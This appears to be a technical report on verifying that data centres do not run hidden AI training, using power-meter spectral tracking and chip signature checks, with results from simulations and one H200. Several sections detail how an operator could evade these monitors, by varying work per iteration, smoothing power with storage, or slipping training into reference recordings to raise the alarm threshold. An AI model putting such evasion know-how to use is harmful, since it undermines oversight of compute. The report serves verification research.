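Suppose each of 10,000 chips draws 200 watts less when it communicates than when it computes. If they all switch to communicating at the same moment, the building's power drops by 2 megawatts. If the chips switch independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total varies by only about 20 kilowatts.

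### The training cadence

The *cadence* of a training run is the number of iterations it completes per second. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) model runs with cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz. In their model, the chips compute for 55% to 80% of each iteration, and their power drops by an average of 30% for the rest. They took these values from published measurements of GPUs and from reports of grid oscillations near AI data centres, because measurements of the newest facilities are not public.

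A *power spectrum* shows how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency. A regular cycle produces a narrow peak, or *line*, at its frequency, so a training run with one iteration per second produces a line at 1 hertz.

Inference under continuous batching has no such line, because the mix of requests changes at every step and separate servers are not synchronised. In measurements from *From Servers to Sites* (2026), GPU power closely followed the number of active requests, which users determine. In *AGFT* (2025), prefill and decode had distinct power levels when the server processed requests in fixed groups, but power fluctuated constantly when the same kind of model was served with continuous batching.

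The line from real training has some width. In Ko and Zhu's model, the length of each iteration varies at random by about 10%. For a cadence of 1 hertz, this spreads the line over about 0.06 hertz, about 20 times the finest detail a five-minute recording can resolve. A lasting slowdown moves the whole line. If a faulty chip lengthens every iteration from 1 second to 1.25, the cadence falls to 0.8 hertz until someone fixes the chip. A test that looks for one tall peak can miss the run because the peak has spread across many frequencies.

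### Following a line that moves

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also look for faint tones that drift. It takes a five-minute recording and works as follows:

1. Subtract the average power and cut the recording into 36 frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and starts 8 seconds after the previous one.
2. Calculate the power spectrum of each frame. Together these spectra form a *spectrogram*, which shows how the frequencies change over time. The method keeps 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, each one-sixteenth of a hertz wide.
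3. Divide each bin by the median of its frame and take the natural logarithm. The result is a *contrast map*. A contrast of 0 means a bin is typical of its frame, and a contrast of 3 means it is about 20 times stronger.
4. Find the path through the map with the highest total contrast, after subtracting one unit for each bin that the path moves between frames.
5. Divide that total by the number of frames and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

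If $L_{k,j}$ is the contrast of bin $k$ in frame $j$, $k_j$ is the bin that the path occupies in that frame and $N$ is the number of frames, the score is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j - k_{j-1}|\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty per bin, set to 1. The penalty reflects the assumption that a real cadence wanders slowly.

The table shows invented contrasts for two short recordings, with three frames and three bins each.

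| Frequency (hertz) | Training, frame 1 | Training, frame 2 | Training, frame 3 | Inference, frame 1 | Inference, frame 2 | Inference, frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8125 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.8750 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.9375 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

In the training recording, the line moves up one bin after the first frame. The contrasts along a path that follows it add up to $3.0 + 2.8 + 2.6 = 8.4$. Subtracting the penalty of 1 for the move gives a score of $7.4/3 \approx 2.5$. A path that stayed at 0.875 hertz would score about 2.0. In the inference recording, the highest contrasts in the three frames add up to 2.3, but the penalty for moving between them would be 4. The best path stays at 0.9375 hertz and scores only 0.33.

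A full recording has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the best one without listing them all. For each bin in each frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, since a worse path to the same bin can never overtake it. In the second training frame, for example, a path can reach 0.875 hertz from the bin below with a running total of $3.0 - 1 = 2.0$, from the same bin with 0.5, or from the bin above with −1.2. The algorithm keeps the path from below and adds 2.8 to its total. The full search needs fewer than 20,000 such comparisons.

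Every recording has a best path, even if it contains only noise, so the verifier must know what scores the declared work produces without hidden training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated recordings of a site running only its declared work and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. A real verifier could use past recordings from the site, but someone would have to guarantee that they contained no training, because secret training during that period would raise the threshold. The verifier might avoid this problem by generating artificial comparison recordings from each observed one.

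### Detection on simulated power

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 without. In each recording, one main job, either training or inference, used 90% of the site's AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. The tracker therefore had to distinguish a strong line from weak ones.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the tracker detected every run whose cadence wandered with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of runs at 1.5 hertz, the largest amount tested. A simpler test based on the tallest peak detected 98% of runs when the cadence did not wander, but only 59% when it wandered by 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4 hertz. Another standard test, which requires the cycle to keep almost exact time for the whole recording, never detected more than 3% of runs, because the random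 variation in iteration length alone makes it fail.

These results depend on how realistic the simulated power is. The training model has some support from published measurements, and Ko and Zhu report that its output resembles public power traces. Kimpson and his co-authors built the inference model and made it fluctuate strongly to make the test difficult, but they did not compare it with measured inference. Suitable recordings are starting to appear. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides recordings of H100 training and inference, taken ten times a second, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides detailed recordings of fine-tuning and inference. Recordings of small systems would help test the inference model, but they would not show what a meter records when thousands of chips share a building.

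### What the meter has to record

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If a cycle repeats once a second, a meter that takes one reading a second always measures it at the same point, and a meter that averages over a second always includes one full cycle, so neither meter's readings show the cycle. In the simulations, detection fell to 33% with one reading a second and to 32% with one-second averages.

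Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate. If it does, it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. Equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the line. When this equipment removed at least 90% of the fluctuation around 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, the tracker detected only 45% to 63% of runs.

Grid companies already have instruments that are fast enough. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes grid monitors that report 30 or 60 times a second. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) finds such instruments highly effective for slow oscillations and less accurate for fast ones. A verifier might therefore be able to check its own meter against the grid company's readings.

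### Attempts to hide the cadence

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight classes of evasion by an operator who knows the detector and its threshold. Four change the timing or length of iterations, one moves the cadence towards the edge of the searched band, two smooth the power within each cycle, and one dilutes the run with other jobs. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings tested. Random pauses hid at most 24% of windows, and at that setting training took 2.6 times as long per token.

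Varying the amount of work per iteration was much more effective. One version hid 55% of windows and another 73%, with no measured or expected loss of throughput. The tracker follows only the best path. Adding up the evidence from all paths instead raised detection of the stronger version from 28% to 36% of windows.

Training runs last far longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine windows. It cannot simply act on the first alarm, because a day contains 288 windows and a compliant site would average about three false alarms. Kimpson and his co-authors instead calculate a $p$-value for each window, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. They convert it into a factor

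$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and multiply the factors as the windows arrive. A window with $p = 0.01$ multiplies the total by 5, and one with $p = 1$ halves it. The verifier raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. For a compliant site, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in 1,000, provided the windows are independent.

With this rule, the verifier took at most six hours to catch each run that used the weaker version. Of the runs that used the stronger version, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. In nearly all the others, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for a month would not have helped.

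The 87% detection rate is an average over randomly chosen cadences, and the missed runs were concentrated in one part of the range. An operator who knows the detector could simulate the planned run and choose a cadence that the tracker often misses, so the chance of escaping could be well above 13%.

In the dilution test, the other jobs were small training and fine-tuning runs, so it does not show how well the tracker would find training among inference servers. In a separate test, three classifiers always recognised a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. The experiments do not cover an operator who trains on 10% of a 100,000-chip inference site, which would still be a run of 10,000 chips.

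### The cost of hiding

Varying the work per iteration slows learning, because it changes how many examples go into each update of the model. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but with diminishing returns. In a standard approximation that Kimpson and his co-authors use, an update based on a batch of size $B$ makes a fraction

$$h(B) = \frac{B}{B + B_{\text{noise}}}$$

of the progress that a perfectly accurate update would make. The *noise scale* $B_{\text{noise}}$ depends on how much the examples disagree about which way to change the weights.

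In the experiment, the noise scale was about 14 small batches, and ordinary training used eight per update. An ordinary update therefore made $8/22 = 36\%$ of the possible progress. An update based on 64 small batches would make 82%, or 2.3 times as much progress for eight times the computation. Unusually short iterations don't make up for this loss of efficiency.

The researchers measured how much extra computation the disguise required by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of text, three times for each schedule. They then worked out how many tokens ordinary training needed to reach the same final loss. Ordinary training needed about 207 million tokens to match the stronger version of the disguise, which therefore required 93% more computation, and about 109 million to match the weaker version, which required 267% more. Adjusting the optimiser settings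 for both ordinary and disguised training reduced the 93% to 81%.

This is evidence that hiding adds a large overhead for one small model, but it does not establish the overhead for a frontier model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 13,500 times as many parameters. In the approximation, the overhead also depends on the noise scale. For the weaker version, it falls from 184% to 53% as the noise scale rises from 8 to 128 small batches, so an operator whose ordinary batches are small compared with the noise scale would have less overhead.

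The approximation also predicts lower overheads than those measured in the experiment. It gives 163% rather than 267% for the weaker version, and only about 25% rather than 93% for the stronger one. This is possibly because it assumes the best learning rate for every batch size, whereas the main experiment did not adjust the rate. The researchers tried one such adjustment, which raised the overhead to 116%. A better method might lower it, so 81% is not a minimum.

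### Power smoothing

An operator could also keep the training schedule unchanged and store energy between the chips and the meter. The store charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, so the meter records almost constant power. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough store would erase the signal, but they did not simulate one.

Operators have good reasons to install such equipment. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) warn that large power swings at the wrong frequency could damage the shafts of power-station turbines. Their paper, from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes measurements from a production training run. Some electricity companies now limit the swings. Southern Company, a US utility, caps fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 hertz at 10 megawatts, according to Cheerla. That frequency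 range includes the tracker's whole search band.

Complying with such a limit may not hide training. The contrast map compares each frequency with the rest of the band, so weakening all frequencies equally has no effect until noise from the meter or other equipment becomes significant. In the simulations, the background fluctuation of a training run had about 1,000 times the power of the meter noise, or about 30 times its amplitude, so smoothing could shrink the fluctuations thirtyfold before the noise matched that background. The margin could be much smaller in a real building, where cooling and other loads add noise.

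The storage needed to remove a simple cycle completely is modest. If the cycle lasts $T$ seconds, the chip computes for a fraction $\rho$ of it and its power then drops by $D$ watts, the store must hold

$$E = \rho(1-\rho)DT.$$

For a one-second cycle with $\rho = 0.7$ and a drop of 300 watts, this is 63 joules per chip. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack with 65 joules of storage per GPU. NVIDIA reports that the new power supplies largely eliminated the variations in a training rack's input power and cut its peak demand by 30%.

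Smoothing deeper drops and slower cycles takes more energy storage. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype that smooths a rack's power with capacitors and a battery. The prototype turned an abrupt 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds, without changes to the training software. Larger storage systems are already in use. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus data centre.

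Software can also smooth power draw by giving idle chips extra work. Firefly, a system by Choukse and colleagues, runs matrix multiplications when a GPU's power drops, which slows training by less than 5%. The extra work wastes energy, and it may not hide training from the tracker, which detected every simulated run that raised power during the communication phase.

The verifier's best response to energy storage is to put a meter between the storage and the chips. A meter on the storage would also work, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Both options are practical for a large battery outside the building. NVIDIA's capacitors, however, are inside the rack's power supplies, so the verifier would need a meter inside every rack, which removes much of the advantage of measuring at the building. A flat power trace would not be evidence of cheating, since an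 honest operator may have bought the same equipment to satisfy its electricity company.

### Slower and less synchronised training

The tracker searches for cadences above 0.3 hertz, but large training runs can be slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per iteration, or 0.1 to 1 hertz. Choukse and colleagues found most of the fluctuation in their production run between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment on a published training trace whose largest dips came about every 22 seconds. A 22-second cycle produces spectral lines at every multiple of 0.045 hertz, which are too close together for the tracker's frequency bins to separate.

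The verifier could also search lower frequencies by using longer frames. This would require longer recordings, which are easy to obtain if the run lasts for weeks. Kimpson and colleagues argue that deliberately slowing the cadence requires larger batches and eventually wastes computation. That may deter an operator who would otherwise train at 1 hertz, but it does not help the verifier detect a naturally slower run. The 96% detection rate therefore applies only to runs with cadences in the simulated range.

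Measurements from a real site support some of the model's assumptions. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) analysed about a year of grid data from a 100-megawatt data centre in Dominion Energy's territory in the US. Its power swung by 10 to 15 megawatts. The swings had a frequency of 0.7 hertz in the summer of 2024, which did not recur. A 0.4-hertz cycle appeared nearly a year after the site opened, but the most common frequency was 0.2 hertz. This 0.2-hertz frequency sometimes drifted continuously and sometimes stayed constant.

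A grid meter can therefore record strong, persistent lines from a data centre, including lines that drift in frequency. But Mishra and colleagues did not identify the work that produced them, so they did not show that a meter can be used to recognise training. The most common frequency was below the tracker's range, although irregularly shaped swings at 0.2 hertz can produce a second line at 0.4 hertz.

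Some training methods weaken the common rhythm. In *asynchronous training*, chips update the model without waiting for each other. This avoids the synchronised power swings, but Choukse and colleagues note that it can make learning less accurate or less reliable. In *low-communication training*, groups of chips work separately for many iterations and only occasionally combine their results. If 100 equal groups were timed independently, their combined power swing would be only about a tenth as large as if they were synchronised. Kimpson and colleagues exclude training without synchronised iterations from the scope of their detector.

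*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when a synchronised run is spread across several sites, the same iteration cycle still appears in the power of each one. A verifier with meters at several sites could look for cycles that match and change at the same time.

### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a regular power cycle, and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

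- a training loop that discards every update
- a program that calculates gradients but never updates the weights
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a chip's power controller switching up and down
- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals

Each of three classifiers labelled at least 97% of each load's recordings as training. Two of the classifiers used several other features alongside the tracker's score. A better classifier might not solve the problem, because no method that uses only power can distinguish two programs that draw power in exactly the same way.

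An operator hiding training has little reason to run a fake training loop, but some of the other loads could occur at an honest operator's site. On a real A100, the researchers found a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz that came from the card's power controller. They expect it to matter less in a large cluster, where the controllers are not synchronised. Inference that repeats the same steps at a steady rate is probably a more serious problem. This might happen on servers that only do prefill, or that work through a large set of test questions in equal batches.

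The verifier could keep a list of known harmless lines at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do. But an operator that knew the list could move its training cadence to one of the ignored frequencies. The list could also soon be out of date, since the data centre's rhythm in the Dominion record changed several times in a year, with each pattern lasting for days or longer.

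Interpretation is even harder when the rules permit some training. If a site may fine-tune models, or train them below a size limit, a training line is not evidence of a breach. The verifier would have to work out which job produced the line and how much computation that job used, and a power reading gives only a loose bound on that amount.

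## Checking that a chip runs only declared work

A verifier can check whether a chip is running the declared work by comparing the chip's signal with earlier recordings of that work, a method Kimpson calls a *signature check*. Classifiers like those in the earlier studies instead test whether the chip is running training.

A signature check and a training classifier can give different results. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, his signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a training classifier raised no alarm. Both results were correct, because the programs were undeclared but did no training. A signature check could also accept training that the operator has declared.

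In 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors check an operator's code while it runs its usual permitted workloads, and record readings such as power draw and network traffic. After that, the inspectors need no access to the code as long as new readings stay close to the recorded ones. If the readings change, or the operator introduces a new kind of workload, the inspectors check the code again. An operator who wants to hide training has to make its readings match those of one of a few specific workloads, which should be harder than making training look roughly like inference.

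The method also limits what inspectors learn. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce similar signals whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity. The operator could therefore use harmless inputs during the recording and keep sensitive ones private. To prevent leaks of the code, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors live on site and have little contact with their home country for a time.

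### How an isolation forest scores a window

Kimpson split the recorded supply current into five-second windows and described each with 25 features, adapted from those Gargiulo and Kulp used to distinguish training from inference. The check therefore uses some knowledge of what training looks like, although it needs no recordings of training.

To score a window, he used an *isolation forest*, a collection of random trees that measures how easily the window can be separated from the declared work. *RIFT* (2026) describes how to build one. For each tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of windows, picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample, and splits the windows at that value. It splits each group in the same way until every window is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual windows tend to end up alone after a few splits.

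If $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits for window $x$ over all the trees, the score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(m)},$$

where $m$ is the number of windows in each tree's sample and $c(m)$ is the typical number of splits for a sample of that size. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021) gives the usual reading, in which a score close to 1 is anomalous and a score of about 0.5 or below is normal.

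Suppose the only feature is the percentage of the fluctuation below 200 hertz, and five declared windows have values of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Isolating the middle window takes an average of 3.0 splits, and isolating the one at 14 takes 2.1. With $c(5) = 2.57$, their scores are 0.44 and 0.57.

New windows with values of 40 or 90 lie above every possible split, so they follow the same path as the window at 14 and also score 0.57. Moving further beyond the declared range in one feature does not raise the score, so a high score requires a window to be at or beyond the edge of that range in many features. This may explain why hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71 in Kimpson's tests. The score therefore did not show which kind of undeclared work had run.

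Kimpson built the trees from recordings of decode, prefill and an idle chip. He set the alarm threshold from separate recordings made on another day, because windows that help to build the trees tend to score lower than new windows of the same work. If $\alpha$ is the share of declared windows that the verifier is willing to flag, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\{s(x)\},$$

the score that a fraction $\alpha$ of the threshold recordings exceed. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 340 windows, half from decode and half from an idle chip, the threshold was 0.629.

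The monitor scored a new five-second window every second. It started an alarm when three of five consecutive scores exceeded the threshold and ended the alarm after five consecutive scores at or below the threshold.

### Results on one H200

The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from 62 runs on one NVIDIA H200, with a 168-million-parameter language model. Kimpson disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference as a separate process, varying the timing of its steps, padding them, and lowering the chip's power limit. The signature check flagged every window of training that ran alongside inference and at least 99.9% of windows for each other disguise. On the test day, it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

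Kimpson also tested the check as a continuous monitor by inserting 192 episodes of training into declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the rest, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, about the time needed to collect three windows that contain some training. The monitor still detected all 188 episodes when he varied $\alpha$ from 1% to 10% or changed the number of high scores needed for an alarm.

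The episodes tested only one disguise, in which training and inference alternated. The detection rates for the other disguises are weaker evidence than the test-day results, because they come from recordings that Kimpson also used while developing the method, and each mix of simultaneous training and inference was run only once.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip ran decode for less than half an hour and did no prefill. Although the monitor raised no alarm during decode, a test this short cannot rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

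### When the reference recordings are wrong

The *reference* is the recordings used to build the trees and those used to set the threshold. Mistakes in either can cause a *loud failure*, in which the monitor raises alarms on declared work, or a *silent failure*, in which it misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. Kimpson produced both failures by leaving some of the declared work out of the reference.

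| Work used to build the trees | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Hidden training episodes | Declared work on the test day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | All 188 detected | One alarm |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 164 of 188 began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | All 188 missed | No alarms |

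The second monitor raises alarms so constantly that it is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong. The third misses hidden training without any such warning. Its trees are built only from decode, so idle windows score highly and push the threshold above the scores of hidden training. With the higher threshold, the monitor also no longer flags prefill, so the verifier gets no sign that prefill is missing from both sets of recordings.

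A verifier could make this mistake in good faith. An inspector who keeps getting alarms on an idle chip might add idle recordings to the set used to choose the threshold. This would stop the alarms, but the detector would also miss hidden training. The safe correction is to add idle recordings to both sets, using different recordings for each.

An operator could also deliberately keep the monitor from detecting training by training while the verifier records the reference. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed, so training needs to fill only about 5% of the threshold recordings to raise it. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of ordinary training to the 340 declared windows, detection of one run that mixed training with inference fell from 100% to zero. Reducing false alarms makes this attack easier. With $\alpha = 1\%$, four windows (20 seconds) of training were enough.

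If the recordings used to build the trees include training, later training looks normal. When Kimpson added 50 windows of training to the 680 declared ones, the monitor missed every window of a full fine-tuning run but still detected every window of LoRA. In the run that mixed training with inference, the monitor still detected 35% of windows after he added 500 windows of training, and none after 1,000.

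### Positive controls

A verifier can expose a silent failure by running a *positive control*, which is work it knows to be training and expects the monitor to flag. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, but the third monitor in the table flagged only 0.17%, so a single control run would have revealed the fault.

A control that is easy to detect can be misleading, because ordinary training differs so much from declared work that it can exceed even a raised threshold. With 18 windows of training in the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training but missed all of the mixed run. LoRA would have been a misleading control for the monitor whose trees included 50 windows of training, because that monitor detected LoRA perfectly but did not detect full fine-tuning at all.

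A useful control must therefore resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work might. This removes part of the method's advantage over a classifier, because the verifier needs examples of disguised training to test the detector, even though it can build the detector without them. The operator may also use a disguise unlike any of those examples.

The control also has to run on the monitored chip, where the operator manages the software. An operator who has blinded the monitor would want the control to trigger an alarm, so they might secretly run a version that is easier to detect. The verifier would need to confirm that the chip ran the control as specified.

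### Proving that the reference is genuine

A positive control can reveal a bad reference only after the verifier has recorded it. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and ensure that the operator cannot train during it, but he made his own recordings honestly and did not test a way to prevent such training.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check whether an object is a real warhead, because they cannot look inside at its secret design. Yan and Glaser describe two approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. In the attribute approach, inspectors check for properties that any warhead should have, such as containing more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the template approach, they compare the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead. A training classifier resembles the attribute approach,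 and a signature check resembles the template approach.

A template system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind experiment. Another, from Sandia National Laboratories, confirms an object's identity using only 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit inspections of many items of the same type, while attributes suit items of different types with similar features. By the same reasoning, a signature check should work better in a data centre where thousands of chips serve the same few models than in one where the jobs constantly change.

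However, Yan and Glaser call confirming that the reference warhead is genuine the most fundamental challenge. If a state supplies a fake as the reference, its other fakes will match it. Yan and Glaser suggest choosing the reference at random from weapons deployed on missiles, where a state is unlikely to keep many fakes.

The verifier of a data centre could similarly record chips at random times while they serve real customers. This would make it harder for the operator to stage a recording, but the reference recording could still include training, because a chip can train and serve customers at the same time. An operator can also change what a chip runs within seconds, whereas replacing a warhead unnoticed is much harder. Wiping the machine's memory just before the recording might help, if the verifier could then check everything the operator loaded onto it.

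Secrecy makes it harder for inspectors to trust a template. Glaser and colleagues point out that inspectors must also be confident that nobody has altered it. In the Sandia system, the template is an electronic file with a single signature covering all of it, so inspectors can never see any part of it. Glaser and colleagues propose storing the secret template on punched cards instead. Public masks would expose selected features, such as the total count in certain energy ranges, and cover the rest.

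AI operators might also object to handing over their recordings, because physical signals can reveal information about users. Kimpson's threat model avoids this problem by assuming that the verifier has the recordings.

### Stability and a thin margin

A genuine reference also has to stay valid over time. Kimpson recorded five decode runs on four different days, and the check flagged only the first window of each run, or 5 of 850 windows in total. Three of those runs were part of the reference, so the result looks better than it would on new recordings alone. The idle signal was less stable. The check flagged 9% of idle windows on the day that set the threshold and 0.1% on the day before.

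References from a single session did much worse. Kimpson built several, each from ten windows of one decode run, and on average they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. The verifier should therefore record over several sessions. All of Kimpson's recordings of declared decode fell within five days, too short a period to show how accurate a reference would remain after months of software updates and hardware wear.

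The idle recordings may also be inaccurate. The recorder had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate, and these can appear in the recording as slower fluctuations that never occurred. An idle chip draws little current, so the variance of these false fluctuations could have been up to 13 times that of the real signal in the idle windows, which largely determined the threshold. Kimpson resampled the two threshold recordings to test how much the threshold depended on them, and it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641.

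Small shifts in the threshold matter because the margin between declared and undeclared work is thin. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and undeclared ones from 0.66 to 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only at the first window of each decode run. In the least conspicuous undeclared run, training and inference shared the chip and neither paused. Its lowest score was 0.658, only 0.029 above the threshold.

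That gap is less than one split in the trees. With the software's default of 256 windows per tree, a score of 0.658 corresponds to about 6.2 splits and the threshold to about 6.9. An operator who made this run slightly harder to isolate could therefore start to get windows past the check. Kimpson fixed his disguises in advance, so nobody knows how easily an operator who could see the scores would close the gap. He also did not test LoRA training diluted with inference, the disguise that was hardest for classifiers to detect.

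### Operators with many workloads

In Kimpson's study, the operator declared only decode, prefill and idle time, all with one small model. The verifier did not need a separate detector for each. The check flagged only one of the 170 prefill windows when the recordings used to build the trees included prefill, but flagged all of them when prefill was left out.

A commercial service might run dozens of models under changing load. If 50 workloads each needed three recordings of 14 minutes, the inspectors would have to supervise 35 hours of recording, and repeat some of it whenever the operator changed a model or its serving software. Scher and Thiergart leave open how finely the parties should define a workload, including whether the same model would need separate signatures on 16 chips and on 128. Defining workloads narrowly would require frequent visits, but broader definitions might leave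 room for hidden work.

Kimpson suggests that an agreement could require operators to declare every workload and treat any other work as a breach. This rule is clear, but it doesn't make the signals of declared and undeclared work easier to tell apart. Each newly declared workload widens the range of signals the check must accept, and an operator might declare an unusual program just so that disguised work would pass. Kimpson did not test how detection changes as the number of declared workloads grows.

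The verifier might shorten the list by recording the parts of a workload instead of the whole. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for individual kernels to detect attacks on GPU programs. The system adds a short marker function before and after each kernel. The marker performs an operation that ordinary kernels rarely use, which causes a spike in the chip's activity counters and shows where the kernel begins and ends. It can also carry details such as the input size, so the system can choose the right recording. A segment matches if its correlation with the recording exceeds 0.8, and the system reports an attack after four mismatches in a row.

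The system detected an average of 96% of attacks that redirected kernels to malicious code, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. It detected 95% of attacks that skipped layers of image classifiers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Very short kernels were harder to check because the counters supplied fewer than 20 readings for some of them. One sorting program had a false-alarm rate of 25%.

If language models share many kernels, a library of kernel recordings might cover many models. Almusaddar and colleagues tested image classifiers and small benchmark programs, so this remains to be shown for language models.

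Their system is also designed to catch an outsider who exploits a bug in someone else's program, rather than a dishonest operator. It relies on the chip's counters, which a dishonest operator might forge. Such an operator could also place the markers around any code. The counters cover only kernels in the same software context as the monitoring program, so they would probably miss training in a separate process unless it disturbed the declared work.

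When another program ran at the same time as an image classifier, the average similarity between the classifier's trace and its baseline fell from 0.982 to 0.897. Almusaddar and colleagues treat this drop as noise that the system should tolerate, but a verifier looking for hidden work would want to detect it.

Another proposed version does the comparison inside the chip. It slowed programs by an average of 4.6% in simulations of a small, much older GPU. Building it into real hardware would require the chip vendor's cooperation, and the verifier would then have to trust the vendor.

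## Alarms, false alarms and supporting evidence

An alarm from a signature check means that a chip's signal did not match its declared work, but it does not prove that the operator trained a model. Kimpson's check flagged every window of a training loop that discarded every update, just as it did for ordinary training. The operator may also have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the declaration or a problem that forced a change of workload. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an *anomaly* under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

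### False alarms across a fleet

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each one took an inspector ten minutes, about 190 inspectors would have to be on duty day and night.

The figure of 1,100 alarms an hour is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. If alarms occur independently, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 60 an hour to about 5,400. That alarm also came while the chip was idle, so it is weak evidence about a busy fleet. The upper limit for decode, 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, would mean 63,000 an hour across the fleet. A training classifier that Kimpson ran on the same day's decode recordings raised three alarms in just under half an hour.

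To limit false alarms to one a day across 10,000 chips, a monitor would have to average 240,000 chip-hours between false alarms, about 27,000 times the figure of 8.8 chip-hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 720,000 chip-hours of declared work with no alarms. The chips could do that much work in three days, but someone would have to guarantee that none of them did hidden work during that time.

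### How rarity changes the meaning of an alarm

The probability that an alarm is genuine depends on how common hidden work is, as well as on the detector. Let $H$ mean that a chip did hidden work in a given hour, and $A$ that the monitor raised an alarm in that hour. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \text{not } H)\,\bigl(1 - P(H)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is cheating, and that a cheating operator would hide work in 1% of its chip-hours. Then $P(H)$, the probability that a given chip-hour contains hidden work, is 0.1%. Suppose the monitor also flags every chip-hour with hidden work, so $P(A \mid H) = 1$. With one false alarm per 8.8 hours, it would also flag about 10.7% of the chip-hours without hidden work. In a million chip-hours, the verifier would expect the monitor to flag 1,000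 with hidden work and about 107,000 without. A flagged chip-hour would have a 0.9% chance of containing hidden work.

The table gives this probability for other assumptions.

| Share of chip-hours with hidden work | One false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours | One false alarm per 1,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

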